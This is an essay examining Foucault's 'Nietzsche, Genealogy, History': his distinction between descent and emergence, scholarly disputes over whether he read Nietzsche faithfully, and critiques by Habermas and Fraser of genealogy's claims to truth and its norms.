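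In *Power and Subjectivity in Foucault*, Dews describes Foucault's account of a later example from France, the public execution of Robert-François Damiens, who had stabbed Louis XV in 1757. Crime was still seen as close to sacrilege, and the ritual was meant to restore the sanctity of the law and display the king's unlimited power, not to reform Damiens.

Nietzsche thought that by his day the purposes of punishment had become so entangled that nobody could separate or define them, because "only something which has no history can be defined". Modern law gives this view some support. An English court that sentences an adult must consider five purposes, including deterrence, rehabilitation and protecting the public. The statute lists punishment first but does not say which purpose takes priority.

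### Why this rules out teleology

In Nietzsche's account, the procedure of punishment came before its present purpose, say deterrence, and the causes of one change need have nothing to do with the causes of the next. The people involved often had very definite purposes, but these differed, and no single aim ran through the whole series of changes. This contradicts a teleological history, in which the present purpose would have been there from early on and guided the changes. There is also no reason to think the series has ended, and Foucault calls the present uses of things "merely the current episodes".

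He also wants historians to record the occasions when something did not happen. His example is that Plato, at Syracuse, did not become Muhammad. Plato went to Sicily hoping to turn its ruler into a philosopher, and failed. Someone who already knows how the story ends tends to leave out such episodes because they led nowhere.

Both men overstate the rule. Nietzsche calls it naive to believe that "the eye is made to see", and Foucault says that the eye first served hunting and warfare. But people hunt and fight with their eyes by seeing. The eye evolved from patches of light-detecting cells, which natural selection kept improving because detecting light was useful. Its present use therefore explains a good deal about its origin, as it does for Sejong's alphabet, which Koreans still use for what he intended. A historian can treat a present use as a hypothesis about the origin, but has to check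 it like any other. A trend can also exist without a goal. Nietzsche himself suggests that communities punish more mildly as they grow stronger. That trend needs only a cause that keeps operating, and it reverses when the cause does.

Descent and emergence overlap in practice, and a historian will usually need both. They call for somewhat different work.

| | Descent (*Herkunft*) | Emergence (*Entstehung*) |
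|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Which separate lines run together in this thing? | What forces met when it arose or changed its use, and who took it over? |
| Evidence sought | Older practices, borrowed words, family trades, mistakes, bodily habits | Datable disputes, changes in who controls a procedure, new reasons for an old one |
| Typical mistake | Choosing one ancestor and calling it what the thing really is | Reading the present use back into the beginning |

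### Is every emergence a fight?

Foucault says that only one drama is ever staged, the "endlessly repeated play of dominations". In his account, differences in values came from some people dominating others, the idea of liberty came from class domination, and logic came from the forceful appropriation of things needed for survival.

Logic does not fit Foucault's account of emergence through domination. Chaves explains that in the passage Foucault cites, Nietzsche derives logic from an illogical habit of treating merely similar things as equal. Nietzsche thinks the habit spread because creatures that quickly recognized food and predators lived longer. These creatures were struggling to survive, but recognizing food does not involve dominating it.

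Justice is a more serious exception, because Nietzsche himself says that it began in agreement. In the *Second Essay*, he describes its first stage as goodwill between people of about equal power, who come to terms through a settlement. In the preface to the *Genealogy*, he calls a balance of power the precondition of all contracts, and so of all law. He had made the same argument in section 92 of *Human, All-Too-Human*. Foucault cites that section, but only for the word *Ursprung* in its title.

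A standoff between equals, in which neither side can make the other obey, is not domination. Foucault could fairly reply that the equals come to terms only because each could hurt the other, and that together they then force settlements on weaker people, as Nietzsche goes on to say. But if every agreement made with power in mind counts as domination, then no evidence could count against the claim that all emergence is domination, and a historian learns nothing from it.

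The shipping container came into general use through domination, bargaining and something like a gift. In the 1950s American shipping companies used containers of different sizes, which did not fit one another's ships and cranes. Committees argued for years over a standard, and each company wanted its own. Malcom McLean's firm eventually gave everyone free use of its patents, since it stood to gain more from a common system than from royalties. On the Pacific coast, the dockers' union accepted the new machinery in exchange for pensions and guaranteed pay, while dockers in many other ports simply lost their jobs. In Foucault's terms, cooperation would be an emergence in which several forces meet and each can refuse the new arrangement, but all of them prefer it to none.

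Foucault's vocabulary made this kind of thing hard to see. According to Declercq, he treated Nietzsche as a loose collection of tools for thinking about relations of power, and he was campaigning about conditions in French prisons the year the essay appeared. Tools that work well for studying a prison may not suit a committee on containers. Saar argues in *Genealogy and Subjectivity* that a genealogist has to use terms such as power, strategy and submission because they give the story its critical force. If so, the historian partly brings domination to the evidence, so finding it everywhere is less of a discovery.

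Foucault's later work distinguishes more carefully between domination and power. In *The Subject and Power*, he describes domination as a situation that a long confrontation between adversaries has consolidated, and that people more or less take for granted. Power is wider and covers any way of acting on what other people might do, including teaching them or giving them advice. Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, thinks the distinction can make Foucault's work more coherent and less one-dimensional about social practices. It would certainly help the 1971 essay. The claim that power in this wider sense is present at every emergence is easy to accept, but it is also much less striking, since even persuading a neighbour to share a lawnmower counts as exercising power.

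Honest persuasion is harder to fit into Foucault's account of emergence, because opponents in the "non-place" share no common ground. Persuading someone honestly requires some, such as a standard of evidence that could have gone against you. In the early 1980s two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. Most specialists did not believe them at first, but by the mid-1990s most did, because antibiotics cured ulcers and kept them from coming back. The habits of the profession, and perhaps the money in acid-reducing drugs, may help explain why this took more than ten years, but they do not explain why the doctors won. Both sides accepted clinical trials, and if the antibiotics had failed, the sceptics would have been right.

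In *Polemics, Politics and Problematizations*, an interview from the last year of his life, Foucault (1984) said that he shut a book as soon as he saw the author accuse an opponent of "infantile leftism". He preferred discussion, in which people answer one another's questions and each has rights that depend only on the dialogue. Mattey (2002), in *Polemics, Politics, and Problemizations*, a set of lecture slides on the interview, contrasts this with polemic, which in its political form makes the other person an enemy to defeat. The rights that both sides have in a discussion give them common ground, which Foucault said in his 1971 essay that adversaries lack. Perhaps in 1971 he was describing how ideas have usually arisen, and in 1984 how he would like people to argue. But if people can argue like that, some ideas can arise from it, and a historian has to find out which ones did.

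Domination and persuasion can also happen in the same place. By Penn's account of his trial, eight of the twelve jurors were ready to convict at first, and four held out. The court used most of the means it had to pressure the jurors to convict, but after two hungry nights the eight joined the four in a verdict of not guilty.

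## Is this what Nietzsche meant by genealogy?

Foucault presents most of the essay as Nietzsche's view, and scholars have long argued about how much of it Nietzsche held. Part of the argument is about the German words for "origin". A more serious charge is that Nietzsche never called his own work genealogy and used the word mainly to mock other people's work.

### The words for origin

Foucault says that Nietzsche briefly sets *Herkunft* (descent) against *Ursprung* (origin) in the preface to the *Genealogy*, but uses them interchangeably in the rest of the book. Critics have objected to this on opposite grounds. In *I am simply a Nietzschean*, Hans Sluga denies that the words are interchangeable, citing two sentences from Nietzsche's second essay. In section 2, Nietzsche writes of the long history of the *Herkunft* of responsibility. Sluga thinks *Ursprung* would not fit here, because an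 origin cannot have a long history. In section 8, Nietzsche writes that the feeling of guilt has its *Ursprung* in the oldest relationship between people, the one between buyer and seller or creditor and debtor, and Sluga thinks *Herkunft* would distort the sense.

Salanskis (2023), in *Sur un Foucault authentiquement nietzschéen, ou comment utiliser généalogiquement les mots*, makes the reverse complaint, that the *Genealogy* contains no such distinction and that some later commentators took it as established because Foucault had drawn it. His best example is section 16 of the second essay, where Nietzsche describes his main hypothesis about bad conscience as a hypothesis about its *Ursprung*, the word that a genealogist should avoid on Foucault's reading. John Pizer had already criticized Foucault's handling of the word in a 1990 article, *The Use and Abuse of "Ursprung"*.

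Nietzsche's German mostly supports Salanskis. In section 4, Nietzsche says the concept of guilt has its *Herkunft* in debts, and in section 8 he makes nearly the same claim about the feeling of guilt, placing its *Ursprung* in dealings between creditor and debtor. Section 12 opens with the *Ursprung* of punishment and soon moves on to the *Entstehung* of law, with no sign that he means a different kind of beginning. An origin can also have a long history, as the origin of species did.

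Foucault could accept nearly all of this, since his footnote lists section 16 among the places where the words are interchangeable. That leaves his claim about the preface, which does not quite hold either. In section 3, Nietzsche asks what *Ursprung* our good and evil have, and he asks seriously, because the whole book grew out of this question. (In the same sentence he uses *Herkunft* for his own family background.) In section 5 he mentions hypotheses about the *Ursprung* of morality, including his own.

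Nietzsche is amused by the answer he gave at thirteen, when he made God the father of evil. He says he later stopped looking for the origin of evil behind the world and began to ask under what conditions people had invented the judgements "good" and "evil". The change of question that Foucault describes is therefore in the preface, but Foucault tied it to a choice of words that Nietzsche did not stick to.

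His notes suggest that he knew this. Chaves describes a card on which Foucault recorded that Nietzsche gives the German soul a multiple *Ursprung* and explains this by its *Herkunft*. Foucault listed the aphorism under both words. But he also made Nietzsche's vocabulary look neater to French readers than it is in German. An aphorism about logic in *The Gay Science* has *Herkunft* in its title, which the French translation gave as "origin of logic". Foucault changed this to "birth of logic" and cited it as a case of emergence.

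### Chance

One of Foucault's footnotes looks worse for his reading than any of this. Foucault writes that the forces in history obey neither destiny nor a regulating mechanism, but "respond to haphazard conflicts", citing section 12 of Nietzsche's second essay. Sluga points out that in that section Nietzsche attacks people who would rather believe in "absolute randomness" than in a will to power at work in everything that happens. Nietzsche calls this a major point of historical method.

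Yet Nietzsche says in the same section that successive changes may follow one another merely by chance (*bloss zufällig*). The two remarks are compatible, as the history of Hagia Sophia shows. Justinian built it as a cathedral, and Mehmed II made it a mosque when he took Constantinople in 1453. The Turkish republic made it a museum in the 1930s, and a later government turned it back into a mosque in 2020. Each change was deliberate and suited whoever controlled the building at the time, but nobody planned the series. So Nietzsche gives Foucault some support for attributing the order of events to chance, but none for attributing the events themselves to it. Foucault also mentions the will to power a few lines later, citing the same section again, so he was not hiding it.

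Salanskis sees a deeper problem, which is that chance and contingency are different things. To say that something happened by chance may mean only that nobody intended it. Darwin used the word this way, and said it merely admits our ignorance of the cause. Nietzsche complained about the rule of chance in history, but he did not think things could have gone otherwise. He denied that the strong could have acted like the weak, and taught people to love their fate. In the 1980s Foucault said that genealogy finds, in the contingency that made us what we are, the possibility of being something else. It is hard to see how Nietzsche could have agreed.

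For a historian, the gap may be smaller than it sounds. The 1971 essay borrows Nietzsche's image of necessity shaking a dice-box. Dice obey the laws of mechanics, but a slightly different flick of the wrist would have given a different number, and historians usually mean only this when they call an event contingent.

### "Real" history, and all of it

The preface also contains the phrase *wirkliche Historie*, which Foucault renders as "effective" history and contrasts with traditional history. Sluga calls this a misreading. Nietzsche uses the phrase when telling Rée to stop guessing and look at documents, so it means real history as opposed to guesswork and is not a criticism of ordinary historians. In Foucault's defence, the French *effectif* often just means "actual", so his French is closer to the German than the English translation is. But he goes on to say that history becomes effective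 when it introduces discontinuity "into our very being", and nothing in Nietzsche's phrase suggests that.

Sluga's larger objection is that Nietzsche wanted a complete history of morality, and Foucault never attempted one. Nietzsche did not think he had written one either. His three essays jump from the end of the pagan world back to the first human societies, and then to a discussion of asceticism not tied to any period. But in a note to the first essay, he hoped his book would encourage others to work on such a history, proposed a prize question on what etymology shows about the development of moral concepts, and asked physiologists and doctors to help.

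According to Sluga, Nietzsche needed the whole history because he wanted to bring down the whole system of values. If a historian shows only that compassion grew out of resentment, people can still say that compassion is truly good. So the historian also has to examine the concept of truth and whatever else people might use to defend their values. But then Nietzsche's criticism depends on a history that nobody is likely to finish. Foucault's histories of prisons or sexuality cover only a few countries over a few centuries, so other historians can at least check them. Foucault also had a smaller aim, which was to stop our values from seeming inevitable.

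Foucault also leaves out Nietzsche's politics. Sluga reads the *Genealogy* alongside notes from about the same time, in which Nietzsche looks forward to a "master race" that will rule the earth and work on humanity as an artist works on material. Leaving this out makes Foucault's Nietzsche much more congenial than the original.

### Was "genealogist" an insult?

Jacqueline Stevens, a political theorist, argues in *On the Morals of Genealogy* (2003) that Foucault mistook a term of abuse for the name of a method. She went through the places where Nietzsche uses the word. In 1873 he mocked the theologian David Strauss, a late convert to Darwin, for putting on the hairy cloak of "our ape-genealogists". In the preface to the *Genealogy*, he attributes genealogical hypotheses, of a perverse and English kind, to Rée, and tells him to write history instead. In the second essay he says the genealogists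 of morals are worthless, and twice he calls them naive. Nietzsche calls his own hypotheses *Herkunfts-Hypothesen*, and they became "genealogical" only in Walter Kaufmann's English translation.

Stevens traces the misreading to the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, whose 1962 book on Nietzsche begins by crediting him with a new concept of genealogy. According to *Genealogy's Hidden Roots* (2025), Jacques Derrida, Michel Serres, Sarah Kofman and others were also debating genealogy before Foucault's essay appeared.

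In *The Genealogy of Genealogy* (2026), Jason Ānanda Josephson Storm, a historian of religion and philosophy, argues at book length that genealogy was not a central term for Nietzsche and that scholars are wrong to treat him as the founder of a historical method. Ryan McDermott came to much the same view in *Nietzsche Was Not a Genealogist*, published in Genealogies of Modernity, and added that when Nietzsche wrote of "my Genealogy" he always meant his book *On the Genealogy of Morality*. But McDermott also found a notebook entry in which Nietzsche considers, without mockery, "my own philosophical genealogy", meaning his intellectual ancestors.

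Nietzsche does insult the genealogists, but he is objecting to the way Rée and others did the work, not to genealogy itself. When he recommends grey over blue, he is telling a genealogist of morals how to be a good one. When he attacks the genealogists, he usually adds the word *bisherigen*, "so far", which limits the criticism to those who had done the work up to then.

The title is even better evidence. German scholars often began a title with *Zur* ("on") when they were contributing to a subject, though Stevens thinks the *Zur* in *Zur Genealogie der Moral* signals distance from a discipline that other people practised. Nietzsche's first scholarly article, in 1867, was *Zur Geschichte* ("on the history") of a collection of Greek verse, and the title of his chapter on morality in *Human, All-Too-Human* begins with the same words. He was writing history in both. Sommer (2019), in the *Überblickskommentar*,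 quotes a letter of July 1887 in which Nietzsche gives "on the genealogy of morality" as both the title and the theme of his new book.

Stegmaier notes that philologists, as well as biologists, used the word for research into family trees, and Nietzsche trained as a philologist. Philologists draw such trees for manuscripts, and work out which scribe copied from which by looking for shared mistakes. This is rather close to Foucault's picture of a historian bent over documents that people have recopied many times.

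By "the genealogy of morality", Nietzsche probably meant the ancestry of morality, and by "genealogists" the people who traced it, which he thought they had so far done badly. Stevens and Storm are right that he did not found a method and name it genealogy. But Stevens also allows that much of what Nietzsche called history is what Foucault's followers call genealogy, so a large part of the dispute is about a label.

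### Race

Storm also charges that genealogy has ties to eugenics (the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children) and to the belief in fixed racial essences. He says that scholars who put everything else in its historical context have not examined this part of their own intellectual history. Such ties are easy to believe because "genealogy" ordinarily means tracing ancestry. American eugenicists in the 1910s drew up pedigrees to argue that poverty and low intelligence ran in families, and in the 1930s the Nazi state made Germans document their ancestors.

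Foucault's footnotes contain evidence for the charge. He remarks that the study of descent often involves race, and cites section 5 of Nietzsche's first essay as one example, without describing it. In that section, Nietzsche suggests that the Latin word for "bad" once distinguished the dark-haired natives of Italy from their blond "Aryan" conquerors. He then wonders whether democracy and socialism are the conquered race's revenge. Later in his own essay, Foucault, apparently speaking for Nietzsche, describes nineteenth-century Europe as a land of "interminglings and bastardy", too weak to create anything.

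This shows that Foucault passed over something ugly in his sources, but it does not make the method racist. Eugenicists drew family trees to prove that descent fixes what people are, whereas Foucault studied descent to show that it does not. His example was the mixed ancestry of people who believed in a German race. Some of the old meaning remains in the essay, such as the claim that children's bodies suffer for their fathers' errors, but a historian can drop these parts and keep the rest.

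Storm also uses the method he criticizes. He proposes to expose genealogy's "lowly beginnings" and "dangerous inheritance", and both phrases echo Foucault's essay. If embarrassing origins were enough to discredit a way of writing history, they would discredit Storm's book too. But he seems to want historians to notice genealogy's blind spots and then find better ways to work.

### What Foucault got right

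The strongest argument that Foucault was faithful to Nietzsche concerns Foucault's treatment of words. Salanskis points to section 4 of the first essay, where Nietzsche says he got on the right track by asking what the words for "good" in various languages had originally meant. The Greek *agathos*, for instance, first meant "well-born". Rée and the English philosopher Herbert Spencer had missed such changes in meaning because the words looked the same. Spencer even wrote of the "essential meaning" of "good" and "bad".

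Salanskis thinks this also explains the odd singular in Nietzsche's title. Nietzsche believed there were many moralities and complained that philosophers knew only their own. The book is therefore the genealogy of what its readers call "morality", as though there were only one.

Foucault saw all this. He repeats Nietzsche's complaint that Rée assumed words had kept their meaning, and when he lists the kinds of event that matter in history, he includes people taking over a vocabulary and turning it against those who had used it. He worked this way himself in his 1976 lectures, where he noticed that French writers around 1700 could call the nobility a nation, one of several inside the same state. In 1978 he built a history of the art of government on the sixteenth-century habit of speaking of "governing" a household, a convent or one's children.

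Salanskis is persuasive here because the evidence includes what Foucault did as well as what he said about Nietzsche. But this is a fairly modest kind of fidelity to Nietzsche, since plenty of historians who have never read him also check what a word meant at the time.

### How Foucault came to the word

*Five Modalities of Michel Foucault’s Use of Nietzsche’s Writings (1959–73)* (Harcourt, 2021) traces the essay to the summer of 1967, when Foucault was rereading Nietzsche. Foucault wrote to his partner, Daniel Defert, that he was beginning to see why Nietzsche had always fascinated him. He had found in Nietzsche a study of the forms the will to *know* had taken in Europe, which readers had neglected in favour of the will to power. Foucault lectured on Nietzsche at Vincennes, an experimental university in Paris, in 1969 and 1970, then at Buffalo, and in April 1971 at McGill University in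 Montreal.

A collection of Foucault's courses and lectures on Nietzsche, edited by Bernard Harcourt and published in French in 2024, helps explain the essay's emphasis. At McGill, Foucault said that people had invented knowledge, and had invented truth later still. He wanted to write a history of truth that did not rely on truth. Nietzsche's *Genealogy* is mostly about morality, but Foucault was reading it for what it could contribute to that history.

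Sluga thinks Foucault was also criticizing his own earlier work, in Nietzsche's name. He observes that Foucault's earlier books described whole systems of thought replacing one another, without saying what drove the changes or from what position Foucault was describing them. In the 1971 essay, Foucault scolds historians for hiding the time and place they write from and the side they take. If Sluga is right, it is no surprise that the essay's account of historians fits Nietzsche badly, since the fault Foucault was criticizing was his own and not Nietzsche's.

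Foucault was slow to call his own work genealogy. In a 1967 interview he said that his "archaeology" owed more to Nietzschean genealogy than to structuralism, the movement critics had assigned him to. In December 1970, in his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, he described part of his planned research as genealogical. But for some time he preferred the word "dynastics" for what would supplement archaeology. In 1975 he finally said that, if he were pretentious, he would title everything he did "genealogy of morals".

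Stuart Elden, who has written several books on Foucault, notes this delay in *Initial Thoughts on Jason Ānanda Josephson Storm's The Genealogy of Genealogy* (Progressive Geographies, June 2026). He recommends Storm's book and agrees that Foucault describes Nietzsche's approach in a way Nietzsche would have rejected, but he is more interested in why Foucault did so. He points out that Foucault meant the 1971 essay to be about Nietzsche. Readers who treat it as the manifesto of a new method are therefore reading later events back into it, which is the mistake Foucault warns against in the essay.

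Elden also doubts Storm's suggestion that Foucault moved away from the word "archaeology" partly because of a controversy over the politics of Georges Dumézil, a scholar of Indo-European myth. Foucault's idea of archaeology drew heavily on Dumézil's work. Elden replies that the dates do not fit. Foucault went on citing Dumézil in his lectures until 1984, with no pause when Storm's explanation would have him keeping his distance.

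### Does it matter?

In an interview that Harcourt quotes, Foucault says that the only valid tribute to thought like Nietzsche's is to use it, "to deform it, to make it groan and protest", and that it is of no interest whether commentators find this faithful. He is right on the main point. Historians have to use twelfth-century records to judge whether the English jury came partly from inquiries into land, and their answer would be the same if Nietzsche had never used the word *Herkunft*.

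Foucault's defenders can add that people often take over one another's words, as happened with "Tory" and "Quaker", which began as insults. This answers Stevens, who says that genealogy does not mean what Foucault says it means. But it is a poor excuse for misreading a text, especially for Foucault, who praises patient work on documents.

Foucault's departures from Nietzsche seriously weaken his claims where he cites Nietzsche instead of arguing, as he does about liberty and about domination in general. If Nietzsche says something else, those claims have no support until a historian finds some. The claim that things have many unrelated ancestors is much safer, because anyone can test it against the history of the jury or the weekend.

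Foucault also gave up Nietzsche's use of the will to power as an explanation and his aim of judging what morality is worth. Historians can manage without the will to power, and are probably better off, since few of them would accept a theory about everything that happens. But Nietzsche had designed this kind of history to pass judgement, so Foucault, who no longer had that aim, needed his own reason for writing it.

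## What is this kind of history for, and can it claim to be true?

Foucault explains why he writes genealogies in the last three parts of the essay. He wants history to unsettle both its readers and its writer. He also makes claims about knowledge there that, taken literally, would leave nobody with a reason to believe any history, including his own.

### Effective history

In part 5, Foucault contrasts "effective" history with history written as though from the end of time. Sluga objects that Nietzsche's phrase for the first kind meant only *real* history. Historians of the second kind write as if the outcome were already settled, and judge earlier people by how far they had got towards it. Foucault thinks this depends on beliefs that few historians would openly defend, such as that truth is eternal and that human consciousness is always the same.

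Foucault says that effective history is "without constants" and that even the noblest feelings have a history. Nostalgia has one. Johannes Hofer, a medical student in Basel, coined the word "nostalgia" in 1688 for a disease of Swiss people far from home, and army doctors were still recording deaths from it in the American Civil War. Today it is a mild pleasure. But Odysseus sits on a beach and weeps for home, and readers who have never heard of Hofer understand why. Historians should not assume either that a feeling has stayed the same or that it has changed.

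Foucault also redefines an event as a reversal in a relationship of forces, not "a decision, a treaty, a reign, or a battle". In 1351 the English Parliament passed a statute to hold wages at their level before the Black Death. In Foucault's sense, the event was that a third or more of the workers had died and the survivors could ask for higher wages, not that Parliament passed the statute. The survivors did ask, and in the long run they got them. This definition is useful for noticing things that a list of statutes leaves out. But sometimes a decision itself reverses the forces, as the church council's ban on priests at ordeals did in 1215.

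In effective history, the historian looks first at what is closest, such as diet, digestion and nerves, and then steps back, as a doctor does to make a diagnosis. Foucault wants history to become a "curative science". *Genealogy between health and illness* (Testa, 2025) traces the same medical metaphors through his Vincennes lectures on Nietzsche. A doctor can prescribe because doctor and patient usually agree on what it is to be well, but Foucault does not say what health would be, a difficulty his critics later pressed.

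Finally, effective historians admit where they stand. Foucault criticises historians who hide this, and contrasts them with Nietzsche's historian, who knows that his view is slanted and says so. The American historian W. E. B. Du Bois did this in *Black Reconstruction* (1935), a book about the years after the Civil War. He told his readers at the start that he would write as though Black people were ordinary human beings, and that he expected to lose part of his audience by doing so. The leading academic historians of the period considered their own work scientific, and many of them assumed that Black people had been unfit to vote. Du Bois's account has held up far better because the evidence supports it, including what the new Southern legislatures achieved, such as setting up public schools. His candour did not make the account right, but readers could learn from it what to check.

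### The historian's own pedigree

In part 6, Foucault argues that the writing of history, like everything else, has a descent and an emergence. He says the historian is of humble birth, tries to understand everything and prefers nothing, and has a "base" curiosity that hunts for the secrets that make great things look small. Foucault compares the historian, who tells people that no past was greater than their present, to a demagogue who tells them that nobody is greater than they are. Both hide their malice, the demagogue behind talk of truth and necessity, the historian behind objectivity and the facts. Foucault traces both back to Socrates. He also counts historians among Nietzsche's ascetics, since they silence their own tastes so that the dead can speak.

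He places the emergence of history in nineteenth-century Europe. In his account, Europeans of that time were too feeble to create anything, so they wandered among other people's monuments with a curiosity that people in great ages did not have.

This is poor history. Thucydides was an Athenian general with rights in gold mines, and Sima Qian, who wrote the first great history of China, held a post at the emperor's court. The nineteenth century was also creative, producing *Middlemarch* and the railways. A better account of how academic history emerged would mention the new national states, which wanted a national past and paid scholars to find it. The great German series of medieval sources, begun in 1819, has a Latin motto about the holy love of the fatherland. Foucault looks for partisan beginnings like this one, yet scholars with no attachment to Germany still use the editions.

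Foucault's more interesting question is how history could produce genealogy from such low origins. He answers that somebody has to seize history and turn it against those origins, as prisoners did with habeas corpus. The genealogist uses the historian's training in documents and dates against the belief that anyone can judge the past from outside time. If that is possible, history's low origins cannot discredit it, because genealogy shares them.

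### Parody, dissociation, sacrifice

In the second of his *Untimely Meditations* (1874), Nietzsche described three ways in which people use the past. In monumental history they take courage from great deeds. In antiquarian history they look after what they have inherited, such as a town or a language. In critical history they judge the past and condemn it. He thought people needed all three, but that each could do harm. Worship of past greatness or too much loyalty to old ways can stop living people from attempting anything, and critics who reject their past forget that it shaped them. Foucault reverses each of these three uses.

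In Foucault's account, monumental history becomes parody. He says historians have long offered their readers identities from the past to wear as costumes. They gave the French Revolution its Romans, the Romantics their knights' armour and Wagner's audiences a German hero's sword. The genealogist hands out so many costumes that nobody can take any of them seriously. In 1839 the Earl of Eglinton held a medieval tournament in Scotland before a crowd of perhaps 100,000. It poured with rain, and young noblemen had come in armour, but people in costume ended up under umbrellas. Foucault's historian would create that kind of absurdity deliberately. Parody works well against pomposity, but someone can laugh at the tournament and still admire courage.

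Foucault turns antiquarian history into the breaking up of identities. He quotes Nietzsche's remark that history makes people happy to have "not an immortal soul but many mortal ones". The genealogist looks for everything that does not fit together, rather than for roots in a native land and language as the antiquarian does. An official survey of 1863 found that people did not speak French in more than a fifth of the communes of France. A Frenchwoman who learns that her ancestors spoke only Breton may feel less securely French. She may also take up Breton with enthusiasm and so exchange one set of roots for another, which the genealogist would then have to examine in the same way.

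Foucault turns critical history into the sacrifice of the person who seeks knowledge, by which he mainly means giving up the idea of a calm, neutral knower whom knowledge leaves unchanged. Critical historians had judged the past in the name of a truth that they alone possessed. When historians examine their own wish to know, Foucault says, they find "instinct, passion, the inquisitor's devotion, cruel subtlety, and malice". He also considers knowledge dangerous because it destroys comforting illusions and multiplies risks, and he quotes Nietzsche's thought that humanity may eventually perish from its passion for knowledge. Religions once demanded the sacrifice of bodies, he says, and knowledge now requires people to experiment on themselves. Barry Marshall, one of the two ulcer doctors, did this in 1984 when he drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach.

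In 1874 Nietzsche judged three kinds of history by whether they helped people to live and create. Foucault says he is returning to these kinds despite the objections Nietzsche raised on that ground. This leaves his own versions without a test, so a historian could keep breaking up identities without ever asking whether anyone was better off.

### "All knowledge rests upon injustice"

Foucault's account of the sacrifice of the knower leads to his most troublesome claim, that the historical analysis of the will to know reveals that "all knowledge rests upon injustice" and that nobody has a right to truth even in the act of knowing. If so, the genealogist's knowledge also rests on injustice, including the knowledge that all knowledge does. Yet near the start of the essay Foucault demands "relentless erudition", a vast stock of source material, and small truths established by a rigorous method.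 It is hard to see why someone with no right to truth should do this work.

Whether the sentence weakens this kind of history's claim to be true depends on what he means by injustice. If he means that people seek knowledge from bad motives, it does not. Berkeley's hostility to the mathematicians, for example, did not make his criticism of the calculus any less correct.

If Foucault means that no claim is better supported than its rivals, then nobody has a reason to prefer his account of punishment to the prison governor's.

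On a weaker reading, between these two, only claims to a view from nowhere fail. Everyone has a perspective, and their interests decide what they look at and what they neglect, which is a kind of injustice to the things they neglect. A genealogist can say this without refuting himself, because he is speaking from a perspective too. Two people on opposite sides of a hill will draw it differently, but both drawings can be accurate. Either drawing can also contain a mistake, which the other person could walk round to check and point out.

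This reading fits part 5 of the essay, where Foucault criticizes historians who pretend to stand outside time, and it gives the documents a role. It doesn't fit the end of part 7, where he says that the will to truth loses "all claim to truth", so it revises what he plainly wrote. Under this reading, he would have to give up the idea that truth is only a hardened error. He would also have less to say against ordinary historians, few of whom think they stand outside time. It still seems to be the version worth keeping.

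In a note to his essay, Saar, a sympathetic reader of Foucault, asks how a story that exposes truth as a construction could be truer than the stories it replaces. He thinks neither Nietzsche nor Foucault gave a plausible general answer, and that both tried to avoid the question by talking about perspectives.

### Habermas's charges

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made the best-known case against Foucault on this point. He holds that people who argue are already committed to standards such as truth, and he bases his criticism of society on them. In *The Genealogical Writing of History* (1986, first published in German in 1984), he accused Foucault of presentism, relativism and reliance on hidden norms, drawing part of his evidence from the 1971 essay.

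Presentism here means bending the past to the needs of the present. Foucault, as Habermas reads him, wants to look at past practices from outside, ignoring what the people involved thought they were doing. Habermas borrows an example from the historian Paul Veyne, the end of gladiator fights in the late Roman Empire. A historian of Foucault's kind would explain it by a change in the form of power, where many people would credit the humane influence of Christianity. Rulers who used to treat the people as a flock of sheep now treated them as children in need of education. Habermas objects that nobody can identify such forms of power without a standpoint of their own. In his view, Foucault compares every period with the disciplinary society he saw around him, and so organizes the whole history around the present while claiming to be a detached observer.

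One reply is that present concerns can prompt a question without determining its answer. Someone worried about prisons today may read the jail registers of 1750, but the registers contain the same names whoever reads them. Foucault was open about starting from present concerns, and Saar recalls that he called his books histories of the present.

Habermas has a stronger case about what people thought they were doing. Theodoret, a bishop writing a few decades later, says that the emperor Honorius banned gladiator fights after spectators stoned a monk who had tried to stop one. The story may be a legend, but a historian who rules out people's own reasons in advance will never find out whether those reasons mattered.

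The charge of relativism is the problem of self-refutation again. If a claim to truth amounts to no more than its effects of power, so do Foucault's claims, and his exposure of psychiatry or criminology shows only that he would like to replace them. Habermas considers one way out, which is that Foucault sided with kinds of knowledge that experts had dismissed, such as what patients and nurses know about asylums. Habermas compares this with the Marxist György Lukács's view that workers could see society more truly because of their place in it. But Lukács also believed that the workers' interest was everyone's interest. Foucault had no such theory, and by his own account rebels become the next authorities as soon as they win.

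But people do not need a privileged view of society to be good witnesses. In 1971 the prison campaign Foucault had helped found got inmates questionnaires about matters such as food, visits and punishments. The inmates knew more about these than most officials did, because they were there. They could be wrong, and other people's evidence could show it. This is a decent answer to Habermas, but it works only if what the inmates said could be true in the ordinary sense, whatever its effects on the prison authorities.

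Biebricher (2005), in *Habermas, Foucault and Nietzsche*, argues instead that Habermas misunderstood the kind of book Foucault was writing. Habermas thought genealogy was meant to be a super-science, more objective than the sciences it attacked. Biebricher thinks it combines checkable documents with deliberate rhetoric, makes only modest claims to truth, and is meant to persuade readers to see their own time differently. He quotes Foucault as saying he had "never written anything but fictions", though Foucault added that truth was not absent from them. In an address after Foucault's death, Habermas conceded that he had met him only once and had perhaps not understood him well.

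Biebricher's answer helps with the charge that Foucault failed by his own standards, but it also makes it easier to excuse mistakes. In his history of madness, Foucault wrote that boats carrying mad passengers had really drifted along the rivers of the Rhineland and Flanders. Historians who checked his sources found towns that had expelled mad people, occasionally by boat, but no such ships. This hardly matters unless the book is meant as history. Most of Foucault's readers, including his admirers, have wanted to know whether the ships existed.

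### Why resist?

The third charge is that Foucault pretends to have no values while relying on them. Habermas observes that Foucault mocked the idea of a right side, yet wrote as if he had taken one. Habermas also says that the suffering of tortured and drilled bodies gives Foucault's readers a motive to resist, but that Foucault never turns it into a justification for resisting.

Habermas took the central question, "Why is struggle preferable to submission?", from Nancy Fraser, an American philosopher who admired Foucault's histories. In *Foucault on Modern Power*, Fraser (1981) argues that Foucault saw so much about power because he stopped asking whether it was legitimate and looked at how it worked. Her examples include the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether anyone is watching and so watch themselves. But Foucault also called such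 arrangements domination and urged people to resist them, so Fraser asks why they should.

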